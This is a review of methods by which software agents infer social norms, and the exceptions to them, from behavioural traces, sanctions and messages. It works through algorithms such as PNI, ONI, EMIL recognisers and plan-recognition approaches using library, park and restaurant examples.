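# Learning norms and their exceptions from behavioural data: a review of norm identification methods

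## What does it mean to learn a norm from behaviour?

Norm identification is the task of using records of what people or software agents do to infer which rules of conduct govern them. It belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with many autonomous programs acting in a shared environment. Researchers in this field also use the terms norm learning, norm recognition, norm detection and norm mining, mostly to mean the same thing. They usually consider a newcomer, human or artificial, that has to fit into a group whose rules nobody has explained to it.

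A norm is a shared standard for what members of a group must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission) in given circumstances. In a library, readers must return their books by the due date, must not talk in the reading room, and may take any free desk. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, writes the three kinds as O, F and P and defines each in terms of the others. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on software agents that follow norms, gives the usual equivalences. Forbidding an act is the same as obliging people to refrain from it (Fp ↔ O¬p), so "no talking" and "keep silent" express the same norm. Permitting an act means that people have no obligation to refrain from it (Pp ↔ ¬O¬p).

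Most norms apply only under certain conditions. The rule of silence applies in the reading room but not in the café, so a logician would write F(talk | reading room). *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) lists the parts of a norm that various formal models distinguish: its type, its trigger condition, the constraint on behaviour, its expiry condition, and the sanction. A sanction is a visible reaction, such as a rebuke or a fine, to a supposed violation. A sanction doesn't prove to a learner that someone broke a norm, because a reader who hisses "shh" may be wrong about the rule or just in a bad mood.

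### Exceptions, violations and habits

Suppose someone shouts in the reading room. On an ordinary day the shout is a violation, a departure from a norm in circumstances where the norm binds. If the fire alarm is ringing and the reader is calling people to the exit, the shout is not a violation, because the alarm is an exception, a circumstance in which the norm does not bind. The two shouts look alike in a log of noise levels, and a learner can tell them apart only if the log also records the alarm. Alarms are rare, so the log will contain few examples of them, which makes learning exceptions a statistical problem as well as a logical one.

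In Alcaraz's formal definition, a norm is "defeated" when another norm permits what it forbids and the condition of that permission holds. For example, the prohibition F(talk) combined with the permission P(talk | alarm) becomes (not alarm) → F(talk), meaning that talking is forbidden when there is no alarm. Under these definitions, the reader who shouts during a fire does not comply with the rule of silence but does not violate it either. Alcaraz notes that most authors treat non-compliance and violation as the same thing.

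On what logicians call the prima facie view, the duty of silence still holds during the alarm, and the shout is a violation in less than ideal circumstances. The logicians Sergot and Prakken instead treat the alarm as a real exception to the duty. Learning exceptions makes sense only on their reading, because on the prima facie view the log would contain no exceptions, only violations, some of them excusable. Exceptions can also have exceptions. If a loudspeaker announces that the alarm is only a test, the duty of silence applies again, and a learner that has picked up "talking is fine when the bell rings" has learned too broad an exception.

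A norm also differs from a regularity. Nearly all visitors to a library may arrive before noon, but nobody expects them to or minds if someone comes at four. Savarimuthu (2011), in *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, names three social practices that surround a norm: a general expectation of the behaviour, a way of enforcing it, and a way of spreading it. According to *Norms and rules* (2026), an Amsterdam thesis on interpreting regulations, a custom becomes a norm when a community starts to enforce it and no longer leaves individuals free to choose.

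This rules out some simple ways of learning. Savarimuthu argues that an agent that copies the majority learns conventions rather than norms, because imitation involves neither expectations nor sanctions. An agent that tries actions and keeps whichever earns the most reward cannot distinguish a norm from a strategy that earns high reward. Both objections seem right, but enforcement is hard for an observer to use as a test, because a norm that everyone follows gives no occasion for it. In a library where everyone keeps silent, nobody needs to be hushed, so an observer would see the same behaviour whether the silence came from a norm, a universal habit or a shared preference for quiet.

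### Why a newcomer has to infer norms

Many groups do not post their rules, and even a written rule can fail to reach the person who needs it. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) lists the assumptions that let designers of software agents ignore this problem: the norms are fixed at design time, every arriving agent learns the full set at once, the membership of the group never changes, and all members know the rules. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent needs some way to identify the norms in force, or it risks breaking them unwittingly.

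*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) adds reasons why telling the newcomer the norms may not work. The communication channel may be too narrow, the parties may lack a common vocabulary, some members may mislead on purpose, and the norms may change after the briefing. Some norms are implicit, so no member could list them if asked. Watching can also fail. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) considers a new agent that sees only part of what happens but knows the possible sets of norms, one of which is in force. The paper defines two versions of the recognition problem and shows that, even with only two possible sets, there are systems in which recognition fails on both versions.

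Norm identification shares its vocabulary with related areas of research. In norm synthesis, designers choose restrictions that will make a system behave as they require, so the norms need not already exist. Researchers on norm emergence study how norms arise in a population. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) surveys their work. Norm extraction from text starts with documents, such as contracts and statutes, that already state the norms.

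*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020), a study of news records of events between countries, points out that the text of a contract marks its norms with phrases such as "must" and "must not" and often contains all the relevant information in one place. In the event records, however, the trigger of a norm, its violation and the sanction may appear in different articles, possibly years apart. A learner has to connect them before it can infer a rule.

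### What a method has to work with

The basic input is a trace, a recorded sequence of states or actions, including any observed sanctions. In the library, a trace might be: enter, sit down, answer telephone, rebuke, leave. In the experiments of Cranefield and colleagues, a trace is a path through a network of places, with an exclamation mark wherever a sanction followed a step. An observer cannot tell from the mark which norm the punisher thought the traveller had broken, or whether the punisher had any norm in mind.

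An observer can learn much more from a trace if it knows the agent's goals and plans. A visitor who never enters the reading room may be avoiding it, or may only have come for the café. To tell which, an observer needs to know where the visitor was going and what routes were open. A plan library is the set of ways in which an observed agent could have reached its goal. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an observer might get it from public facts such as bus routes and timetables, or infer it from behaviour. Otherwise, the observer may have to assume that other agents are like itself. Oren and Meneguzzi justify a shared plan library by appealing to the physical structure of the environment, since every driver can know which roads lead from one town to another without knowing where the police enforce the speed limit.

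People can also supply labels. A librarian might mark each incident recorded over a week as acceptable or not, which gives a learner direct evidence about violations and exceptions that traces alone contain only indirectly. Other labels record what an agent did without judging whether it was right to do so. For example, Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) learns from a table of situations, each labelled with whether an agent performed a certain action.

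The input can also include norms that the user already knows, as in ARIA. ARIA takes the norm as given and searches only for the circumstances in which it stops applying or applies again. This is a much narrower task than finding the norm, and if the user starts with a norm that nobody follows, ARIA will still return exceptions to it.

Besides these data, a method needs assumptions about what kind of norms to look for. Candidate norms are the possible norms that the method compares with the data, and its norm language is the set of forms they can take. Some methods also need an estimate of the compliance rate, the share of occasions on which agents deliberately follow the norms. If readers rarely try to follow the rules, a week of noise in the reading room is weak evidence that talking is allowed.

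### Different norms, the same trips

Even complete and accurate traces may fit several norms equally well. Cranefield and colleagues show this with a graph of four places, a, b, c and d. Let one-way roads run from a to b, from a to c, from b to d and from c to d. An agent that wants to get from a to d can go through b or through c, and has no third option. Now compare two norms:

- "Do not go to b after a" is a prohibition. It rules out the trip a–b–d and leaves a–c–d.
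- "Go to c after a" is an obligation. It too rules out a–b–d and leaves a–c–d.

The two norms allow exactly the same trips, so more data will not distinguish them. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between them after an observation D are the prior odds multiplied by p(D | first norm) / p(D | second norm). If agents choose among the permitted trips in the same way under both norms, every trip is equally probable under both, so the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change.

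Sanctions do not help distinguish these two norms, since an agent would break either one on arriving at b. They could help with other norms, such as "visit c at some point". This norm also leaves only a–c–d, but an agent can break it only by finishing the trip without visiting c. If sanctions immediately follow violations, as Cranefield and colleagues assume, a sanction at d is evidence for this norm, while a sanction at b is evidence for one of the other two.

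There may also be no norm at all. If agents without a norm chose between the roads by tossing a fair coin, ten trips in a row through c would happen by chance once in 1,024 cases, and an observer could reasonably suspect a rule. If the road through b were full of potholes, the same ten trips would be almost no evidence of one. The inference depends as much on what the observer believes about the agents' reasons for choosing a road as on the trips.

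Whether two norms are equivalent depends on the surroundings. If an agent can travel from a to d only through b or c, prohibiting b has the same effect as requiring c. If a new road then connects a to d through e, the prohibition allows the new route but the obligation forbids it. An agent that had learned the wrong norm would have behaved perfectly on the old map, and its error could affect its behaviour only after the new road opened.

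For this reason Cranefield and colleagues score a learner by the conduct it allows, not by whether it recovers the original wording. Behavioural precision is the share of conduct allowed by the learned norms that the true norms also allow. An agent with low precision risks violating the true norms. Behavioural recall is the share of truly allowed conduct that the learned norms allow. An agent with low recall avoids conduct that is permissible. Suppose that on the larger map the true norm is "do not go to b after a" and the learner has settled on "go to c after a". The learned norm allows one trip, which is permissible, so precision is 100%. But it rules out the trip through e, one of two permissible trips, so recall is 50%. If the true and learned norms are swapped, precision is 50% and recall is 100%. The agent then considers two trips acceptable when only one is, so it will commit a violation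 half the time if it picks between them at random.

### Watching, trying and asking

A newcomer to the library could watch what others do, start talking and see what happens, or ask the librarian. The review of norm-mining methods in Alcaraz's thesis likewise sorts those involving agents into observing, experimenting and communicating. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller, peer-reviewed version of that review. It places methods that work on stored data, without following agents' interactions, in a separate branch and divides them by how structured the data are, from databases through contracts to free text.

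Each way of learning from agents has a drawback. Observation is safe, but it struggles to detect prohibitions when everyone complies, because the observer never sees a violation. Alcaraz and colleagues call the detection of prohibitions without enforcement "fundamentally underdetermined from behavior alone". For example, the fact that nobody does handstands in a reading room is little evidence of a rule against them. Experimenting is fairly simple to set up, but the learner has to break norms to find them, and it misses any norm it never happens to trigger. Communicating is also relatively safe, but the review rates it the hardest to implement, since agents of different makes need a common language for norms.

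Savarimuthu had drawn much the same division in 2011, as learning by doing, observing and communicating, and argued for combining them. In his simulation, 100 agents met in random pairs and chose a side of the road to drive on, each gaining a point if they matched and losing one if they did not. They settled on a common side fastest when each agent used all three methods, learning from its own encounters, watching another agent, and asking another about its results. As he says, this is unsurprising because such agents have more information. The result concerns how quickly a population forms a convention, so it gives little guidance on how well a newcomer could identify a norm already in force.

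The evidence across the field is thin. Alcaraz and colleagues found 35 suitable studies from 2009 to 2024. Six had no experimental results, and 13 used toy examples, with small worlds and no real data. The other 16 used more elaborate experiments.

Anyone choosing among the methods therefore has to consider more than the reported scores: what a method must be given beforehand, how its computing requirements grow, and which human errors make its results wrong. The need for prior knowledge alone can rule a method out. A method that compares an agent's route with the alternatives is useless where nobody can list the alternatives, and one that learns from rebukes must be able to recognise a rebuke.

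Small examples make it easy to underestimate how much computation norm learning requires. Cranefield and colleagues ran their experiments on a graph of 35 places, where the single form "after x, never visit y" already yields 35 × 35 = 1,225 candidate norms. If norms are considered in combination, n candidates make 2ⁿ possible sets. Looking for one norm at a time can still be hard. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, Dell'Anna and co-authors proved in 2022 that it is NP-complete to find a single conditional norm with a deadline that correctly classifies a collection of traces, which means that no known algorithm stays fast on every large case.

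Human error has several sources. Agents break norms, onlookers punish the wrong person or ignore violations, and the people who write rules for a machine forget unusual cases. Alcaraz proposes learning exceptions from behaviour to address these forgotten cases, which should also reduce the designer's work, scale better and leave less room for human error. That is plausible for designers' omissions, but a method that learns from people's behaviour also learns from their mistakes. If most library readers sit silently through a fire alarm because nobody wants to be the first to make a fuss, a learner using the library's records will conclude that the rule of silence has no exception for fires.

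## Can norms be learned from the punishments that follow behaviour?

A newcomer who hears a librarian shush another reader can infer that the reader probably broke a rule in the last minute or so. After several such incidents, the newcomer may notice what the offenders had in common. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues based two algorithms on this reasoning, one for obligations in 2010 and one for prohibitions in 2013. Both use association rule mining, which finds things that tend to occur together in a database, such as products that shoppers buy on the same trip.

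### Working back from the rebuke

An association rule has the form X → Y, meaning that records containing X tend to contain Y as well. Analysts usually judge a rule by two numbers:

- support(X → Y) = records containing both X and Y ÷ all records
- confidence(X → Y) = records containing both X and Y ÷ records containing X

Suppose a log covers 40 visits to the library. In 10 of them the visitor answers a phone, and in 8 of those 10 a rebuke follows. Nobody else gets a rebuke. The rule "phone → rebuke" has a support of 8/40, or 20%, and a confidence of 8/10, or 80%. Every visitor sits down before any rebuke, so the rule "sit → rebuke" has the same support, but its confidence is only 8/40, or 20%. Judged by confidence, answering the phone is the more likely offence.

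The algorithms of Savarimuthu and colleagues take the episodes that contain a sanction and calculate what share include a given action or sequence of actions. In effect, this is the confidence of the reversed rule, "rebuke → phone". This measure is useful where people seldom punish. If librarians rebuked only one caller in ten, the confidence of "phone → rebuke" would fall to 10%, but phone calls would still precede every rebuke. The drawback is that sitting down also precedes every rebuke, so both actions score 100%.

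### Forbidden actions in a simulated park

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes the later algorithm, Prohibition Norm Identification (PNI). Agents walk about and eat in a park, and some drop litter. A few agents object to this and shout or shake their heads at anyone who does it. An observing agent remembers recent events, and when it notices a sanction, it extracts the offender's last few actions. The number of events it looks back over is called the window size.

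The paper works through ten such episodes with a window of three. One is eat–litter–move and another is litter–eat–litter. The observer has set a threshold of 50%, so a candidate norm must appear in at least half of the episodes. The search goes from short sequences to longer ones:

1. Eating and littering each occur in all ten episodes, and moving occurs in four. The algorithm discards moving.
2. It builds pairs from the remaining actions. Eat–litter occurs in ten episodes, litter–eat in five, eat–eat in one and litter–litter in none. It keeps eat–litter and litter–eat.
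3. It builds sequences of three. Eat–litter–eat occurs in three episodes and litter–eat–litter in two, so both fail.

This leaves four candidates: eating, littering, eating then littering, and littering then eating. Moving can safely be discarded early because a sequence that includes it can't be more common than moving itself. This also saves a lot of computation, since 24 kinds of event and a window of five give 24⁵ possible full-length sequences, or almost 8 million. The paper reports consistent results with 8, 16 and 24 kinds of event, but notes that the computation grows as an agent considers more kinds.

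PNI adapts WINEPI, a procedure Mannila and colleagues published in 1997 for finding frequent sequences of events. The adapted version also considers sequences that repeat an event, because some norms depend on repetition. For example, park authorities might tolerate one piece of litter but punish the second, and an auction house might forbid someone who has just won three items of one type from bidding for a fourth.

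Raising the threshold to 100% still leaves eating, littering, and eating then littering as candidates. Eating is allowed, but every litterer in the example had also eaten, so more episodes of the same kind wouldn't rule it out. A high threshold can also exclude a real norm. If nine rebukes in ten are for litter and one is for picking flowers, flower-picking will fall well below a 50% threshold.

The agent resolves the ambiguity by asking a neighbour whether each candidate is a norm. The paper argues that this is better than asking for all the norms at the start, because the agent can ask a precise question and has some evidence of its own if the neighbour lies. That seems reasonable, but it means PNI only narrows the list of candidates, and someone who already knows the norm has to identify it.

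The main park simulation had 100 agents. Fifty never littered, 46 did, and four punished litterers without littering themselves. In a sample run where agents could ask only punishers about the norm, all had identified it by iteration 91. When they could ask anyone who had already identified the norm, they needed seven iterations. Most of the extra speed therefore came from agents passing on the answer, and the experiment provides little evidence about how accurate the mining was.

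### Missing actions in a simulated restaurant

Suppose a customer orders, eats, pays and leaves without tipping, and the waiter shouts at him for not leaving a tip. PNI would treat paying and leaving as possible offences, since they come before every such outburst, and could wrongly identify paying as forbidden. A missing action is harder to find than a forbidden one because the log records only what people did, and there are countless things the customer didn't do.

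The earlier algorithm, Obligation Norm Inference (ONI), narrows the search by comparing episodes that contain a sanction with episodes that don't. It looks for common sequences in the sanctioned episodes, such as pay–leave, then searches the other episodes for longer sequences that contain the same actions in the same order. In Savarimuthu and colleagues' example, two of the six unsanctioned episodes include paying and leaving, and in both the customer tips in between. ONI therefore proposes O(tip | pay), an obligation to tip after paying, and the agent again asks a neighbour to confirm it.

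ONI needs to observe both people who neglect the duty and people who fulfil it. If no customer ever tipped, comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned episodes would not reveal that a tip was missing. The comparison can also include harmless differences. If people who tip also tend to thank the waiter, thanking him becomes a candidate obligation.

It also handles exceptions badly. Suppose the library's log records fire alarms as events, and contains shouts that drew a rebuke and shouts during alarms that didn't. Because the alarm is present in the unsanctioned episodes and absent from the sanctioned ones, ONI would infer that people are obliged to sound the alarm before they shout. PNI would miss the exception because it ignores episodes without sanctions.

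The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. Savarimuthu and colleagues varied the window over sets of 20 attempts at inference:

| Window size | Attempts in which tipping was the only candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 event | 5% |
| 2 events | 30% |
| 3 events | 55% |
| 5 events | 85% |

With a window of one, tipping appeared among several candidates in another 65% of attempts and didn't appear in the remaining 30%. Widening the window from five to ten didn't improve the results further, because at most five different events could precede a sanction in this restaurant. Someone applying the method elsewhere wouldn't know the right width in advance.

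The number of candidate norms also depended on ONI's two thresholds, one for sanctioned episodes and one for unsanctioned ones. Lowering both from 100% to 50% raised the number of candidates from 9 to 57. An agent can adjust such settings when it fails to find a norm. An agent that remembered only the last five iterations needed 99 attempts to find the tipping norm, while one that could change the length of its memory needed 28.

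### When the punishers leave

Norms change, so agents using either method repeat the inference at intervals and delete any norm they can no longer find. In one restaurant experiment, the waiters punished no one between iterations 300 and 600. Agents began to drop the tipping norm around iteration 400, and by iteration 500 none still had it. After the waiters resumed punishing, some agents had found the norm again by iteration 700, and all had by 850.

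The park experiment on change used four separate societies and 50 agents who could move between them. Two punishers punished 25% of littering, and two others punished 5% of eating. In one of the societies, the last punishers left at about iterations 440 and 463, and both norms had disappeared by iteration 560. This was partly because some agents who knew the norms moved away and newcomers arrived knowing none. In another experiment, agents could remember the norms of societies they had left. On average, 77% of agents in a society then had its norm, compared with 47% without this memory.

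The agents in the restaurant may have been wrong to drop the norm, because the simulation still had 25 customers whose role was to tip, and a society can keep a norm while its enforcers are away. Sanctions may also stop because everyone has accepted the norm, as *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges. An agent that drops the norm in that situation may break it, get punished and have to learn it again.

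The more people comply with a norm, the fewer sanctions there are to learn it from. If people have N opportunities to break a norm, break it on a share v of them, and are visibly sanctioned for a share q of their violations, an observer can expect roughly N × v × q sanctions. With 1,000 opportunities and a 25% chance of punishment, that is 115 sanctions if people break the norm 46% of the time, but only two or three if they break it 1% of the time. The simulated societies had many violators: 46 of the 100 agents in the main park simulation were litterers, and 21 of the 46 customers in the restaurant never tipped. Cranefield and colleagues later tested norm mining against a Bayesian method that also learns from compliance.

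### Knowing a sanction when you see one

Both algorithms assume that the observer can recognise a sanction before it has learned the norm. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* leaves this to a separate module, which for software agents in a virtual world would read faces, messages and gestures. This can be difficult even for people. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of car horns, which drivers use both to rebuke one another and to warn of danger. A learner that treated every honk as a rebuke would look for violations where there were none, even if no punisher were mistaken or malicious.

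*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of human learning, uses the term metanorms for informal rules about how to enforce norms, and notes that they vary substantially across societies. A learner trained where people shout at offenders may therefore fail to recognise a raised eyebrow as punishment somewhere else.

The sanction must also come soon after the offence. A speeding ticket that arrives two days later falls outside any short window, and a longer window includes more innocent events. Some sanctions, such as privately thinking less of someone, leave no visible trace. PNI is based on the view that most social norms carry immediate sanctions, which is plausible for litter and noise but less so for gossip or a broken promise.

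### Learning from punishment without stating a rule

ONI and PNI produce norms that a person can read. Agents can also learn how to behave from punishment without stating a norm, through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Using this method, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that a pointless rule can help a group learn a useful one.

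The 2021 manuscript of this study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describes a game in which eight agents at a time gather berries for four points each. One colour of berry is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, every further berry it eats is worth only one point. The delay makes it very hard for an agent to work out which berry poisoned it. In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and the game marks any agent that eats one. Other agents can see the mark, but the marked agent can't. An agent gains 15 points by zapping a marked agent and loses 20 by zapping an unmarked one, and the target loses 35 either way.

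The agents learned to avoid the poison only with the taboo, and they spent even less time poisoned when the researchers added a "silly rule", an identical taboo on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues explain that the extra violations gave the agents more practice at punishing. This skill carries over from one rule to another, and faster, more reliable punishment makes every taboo easier to learn. Consistent with this explanation, among 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The silly rule also had drawbacks, and it raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training.

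The researchers set the taboos and the game marked the offenders, so punishers didn't have to identify any norm, but offenders had to learn which berries led to punishment. To test what an agent had learned, the researchers put it alone in a room with a single berry and timed how long it took to eat it. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one. The test shows which berries an agent avoids, but not whether it avoids them because of poison or punishment, since the agent learned from a single score that combined the effects of both.

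Vinitsky and colleagues come closer to an explicit norm. They gave each agent a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in it. All agents share a record of every occasion on which one of them could have zapped another. Each entry has a label z, which is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it held back. If Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of punishment in scene c, training reduces the average of

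−[z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))],

which is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to scenes that led to punishment and low ones to scenes that didn't. Restraint therefore counts as evidence of approval. Punishments are rare, so the researchers averaged the two kinds of occasion separately to give them equal weight.

The classifier thus learns which scenes are more common before punishment than before restraint, a comparison PNI leaves out. In the library log, phone calls occur in all 8 visits with a rebuke but in only 2 of the other 32, while sitting down occurs in every visit. A classifier trained this way could tell the two apart. It could also learn an exception if something in the scene, such as a flashing alarm, showed when the exception applied.

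In this system the agents also create the norm they learn. Each agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would punish, and is penalised for punishing otherwise, so a chance pattern in early punishments can grow into a norm. In one game, agents plant berries in three colours, and a colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers concentrated more on a single colour and earned more in total than groups without them. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The researchers had no pre-existing norm to score the classifier against, so they measured how well it predicted punishments. It predicted them accurately from a single image.

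The game made that easier by colouring each agent according to the last berry it had planted. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can handle only norms with a visible cue of this kind. It would do poorly on the tipping norm, because a single image of a customer leaving doesn't show whether he tipped.

In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the researchers let the classifier keep learning throughout training, and the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They couldn't establish why. The agents may have stopped misbehaving, which left the classifier without new examples of misbehaviour, so it lost the ability to recognise it and the misbehaviour returned. Alternatively, stray punishments of cooperative agents may have trained the classifier to recommend punishing cooperation. As a remedy, the researchers stopped the classifier from learning after a fixed number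 of steps. This preserves the norm it has learned but prevents it from learning a new one if the group later changes what it punishes.

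## Can norms be learned from what people habitually do and avoid?

When people comply with a norm, they leave few punishments to learn from but plenty of ordinary behaviour. The simplest way to use that behaviour is to count it. For an action a in a situation s, an observer calculates

share = agents seen doing a in s ÷ agents seen in s

and accepts "do a in s" as a norm if the share exceeds a threshold, say 80%. Suppose that 47 of 50 library visitors lower their voices at the reading-room door, and 45 walk round the left side of the reception desk. Both actions pass, with 94% and 90%, although only the first follows a norm. The share shows how common an action is, and convenience can make an action as common as a duty can. The threshold can also exclude real norms. If only 35 of the 50 return their books on time, the obligation to do so scores 70% and fails.

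### Requiring someone to say "must"

EMIL, a European research project on how norms arise, dealt with this problem by requiring a second kind of evidence. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes the norm recogniser in the project's software agents, which takes in both behaviour and messages. A message may be a statement of fact ("When asked, Paul answers"), a request, a command, a permission or a judgement ("It is impolite not to answer when asked").

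The agent forms a candidate norm only from a command, permission or judgement. It then watches what others do and accepts the candidate once the share of people complying exceeds a threshold. If it sees no further examples within a fixed time, it drops the candidate. The agent would therefore never treat walking to the left of the desk as a norm unless somebody told it that people must do so. It would also miss any norm that nobody mentions. Cranefield and colleagues object that such an observer must already know how to interpret normative statements, which a newcomer to a society may not.

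*Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*, Bradford's replication of one of the EMIL models, turns the idea into an explicit rule. An agent accepts an action as a norm if the action's observed share exceeds the agent's personal threshold, which lies between 0 and 70%, and the accumulated strength of messages about the action exceeds 1. When a new message arrives, the agent squares the old strength and adds the strength of the message, so a message of strength 0.3 raises an action's strength from 0.5 to 0.5² + 0.3 = 0.55. The strength fades over time unless more messages arrive.

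In this replication, agents send messages of random strength about whatever they are doing. Common actions therefore receive the most messages, so the second test partly repeats the first. The second test would be better at excluding habits if people mostly said "must" about things they expected of one another.

The EMIL simulations mainly concern how norms arise. In *Normal = Normative?*, Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009) argue that when a barrier stops agents moving between social settings, those with a norm recogniser can form new norms regardless of which actions are most frequent. Cecconi and colleagues had agents colour the cells of a grid red, black or grey. The grid always ended up one colour when agents had no norm recogniser, but could end up with two or three when they did. No colour was the correct norm, so the result doesn't show how accurately an agent would recognise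 a norm that already existed.

Bradford also questions an EMIL result in which norm recognisers agreed on an action more readily than imitators did. The original model had four settings, each with two actions of its own, plus one action, such as standing in line, that was available in all four. The recognisers settled on this shared action. Bradford suspects that the result depends on having such an action, and points out that agents who only stand in line never do what they were queuing for.

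In a separate line of work, a visiting agent uses whatever data it can get. *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2012) lists the system's log file, interactions with local agents, and direct observation as sources. *Potential norms detection in social agent societies* (Mahmoud, Mustapha and colleagues, 2013) presents the Potential Norms Mining Algorithm, which, according to Alcaraz and colleagues, formats the data, filters it, and extracts potential norms from the observed events.

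*Building norms-adaptable agents from Potential Norms Detection Technique (PNDT)* combines this algorithm with a store of the agent's beliefs and with processes for observing, verifying and updating norms. The technique is meant to work even when no third party punishes anyone. Cranefield and colleagues say that a 2012 method by Mahmoud's group needs a sanctioning signal, so this may not be true of every version. Without sanctions or messages, the technique could easily list a common habit as a potential norm, and the verification step would have to remove it.

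### Comparing the route taken with the routes available

Counting works even worse for prohibitions. None of the 50 visitors climbed onto the roof or entered the director's office, so "never do this" scores 100% for both actions, whether or not a rule forbids them.

In their 2013 method, Oren and Meneguzzi therefore look for prohibitions only among things an agent could have done on the way to its goal. The observer has a plan library, called a hierarchical task network, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Flying to Paris might consist of buying a ticket, getting to the airport (perhaps by one of several routes) and taking the flight. A plan recogniser can use this library to work back from a series of actions to the goal and plan behind them, much as a parser works back from a sentence to the grammatical rules that produced it.

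Each norm in this method belongs to a task. For example, the formula F_travel(X,Y) at(london) means that someone travelling from any place X to any place Y must not pass through London. For each trace, the basic algorithm does the following:

1. It identifies the agent's goal and the plan the agent followed.
2. It records every task and state in that plan as a possible obligation, and as definitely not prohibited.
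3. It lists all other plans with the same start and goal. Anything they contain that the agent's plan doesn't becomes a possible prohibition.
4. It keeps only the obligations that every trace for that task has fulfilled, and deletes any prohibition on something an agent has done.

Suppose a library reader wants to get from the entrance to the reading room. There are three plans: cross the lobby and take the stairs, cross the lobby and take the lift, or cross the lobby and go through the archive. Readers must not go through the archive, but the observer doesn't know this. Leaving out the entrance and the reading room, which every plan includes, the observer's lists develop like this:

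| Visit | Route taken | Possible obligations | Possible prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lobby, stairs | Lobby, stairs | Lift, archive |
| 2 | Lobby, lift | Lobby | Archive |
| 3 | Lobby, stairs | Lobby | Archive |

The observer has found a prohibition that nobody broke or enforced. An algorithm that infers norms from rebukes would have missed it, because there were no rebukes. The roof and the director's office never appear on the list, because no plan for reaching the reading room goes through them.

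The observer also lists crossing the lobby as a possible obligation, although readers have no other way in. As future work, Oren and Meneguzzi propose filtering out obligations that agents fulfil only because they have no alternative. They suggest that some of the other surplus obligations may reflect informal conventions.

The method can also extend a prohibition too far. If the map room can only be reached through the forbidden archive, nobody will be seen in the map room either, and the observer will list both rooms as forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi consider such errors harmless in practice, since an agent that obeys the real prohibition can't reach the other place anyway. The error would matter if the library later opened another door to the map room.

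The basic algorithm doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. It lists the same prohibition after two visits as after ten, although readers choosing among the three routes at random would have a 44% chance of avoiding the archive on both of two visits and less than a 2% chance of avoiding it on all ten. Readers might also avoid the archive simply because they dislike the smell of old paper.

### When somebody takes the forbidden route

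If one hurried reader cuts through the archive, the basic algorithm permanently deletes the prohibition, however many readers later walk round it. Likewise, if readers must sign a register in the lobby and one forgets, the algorithm removes that obligation from its list.

A legitimate exception also makes the observer conclude that a norm doesn't exist, even though nobody has violated it. For example, staff might send readers through the archive one morning when the stairs and lift are closed. Because the method ties norms to tasks, it could learn that people may enter the archive to deliver documents but not to reach the reading room. However, it can't express "unless the stairs and lift are closed". Oren and Meneguzzi leave such conditions to future work.

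Their extension for violations replaces deletion with counting. For each possible norm, the observer keeps one count of the evidence for it and another of the evidence against it, and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose that in 20 visits, 14 readers take the stairs, 5 take the lift and 1 goes through the archive. The counts for prohibitions are:

| Place | Visits avoiding it | Visits using it | Ratio |
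|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Lift | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Stairs | 6 | 14 | 0.43 |
| Lobby | 0 | 20 | 0 |

With a threshold of 10, the observer correctly concludes that only the archive is forbidden, despite the violation. With a threshold of 2, it would also conclude that the lift is forbidden. A suitable threshold depends on the number of routes. If readers were free to use any of ten routes and chose them equally often, they would avoid each one nine times as often as they used it, so an observer with a threshold of 8 would wrongly conclude that all ten are forbidden.

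Cranefield and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when they later compared this method with their own. If the observer in the library used that threshold and counted evidence for obligations in the same way, it would conclude that readers must take the stairs (14 ÷ 6 = 2.3) and must not take the lift. The extension can therefore mistake a popular habit for a norm, as a simple frequency threshold can.

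Oren and Meneguzzi describe a count of evidence against each obligation, but no step in the published pseudocode increases it. The algorithm accepts any obligation that has some evidence for it and none against, so after the single trip through the archive, going there would look both obligatory and forbidden. A final check removes such contradictory pairs, so one violation would again eliminate the prohibition. Increasing the count of contrary evidence whenever an agent passes up an available place would fix this.

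Another rule accepts a prohibition if nobody has been seen breaking it, even without any evidence for it. This puts the roof and the director's office back on the list. A newcomer with no reason to go to either place loses nothing by avoiding them, but the list becomes a poor description of the library's norms.

### What the counts cost

The extension needs two counts for every possible obligation and prohibition in each task. A state is a full description of the situation, so each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Twenty such facts give 2²⁰ states, or about a million. With 50 tasks, two kinds of norm and two counts for each norm, the observer would need about 210 million counts, not including those for norms about subtasks.

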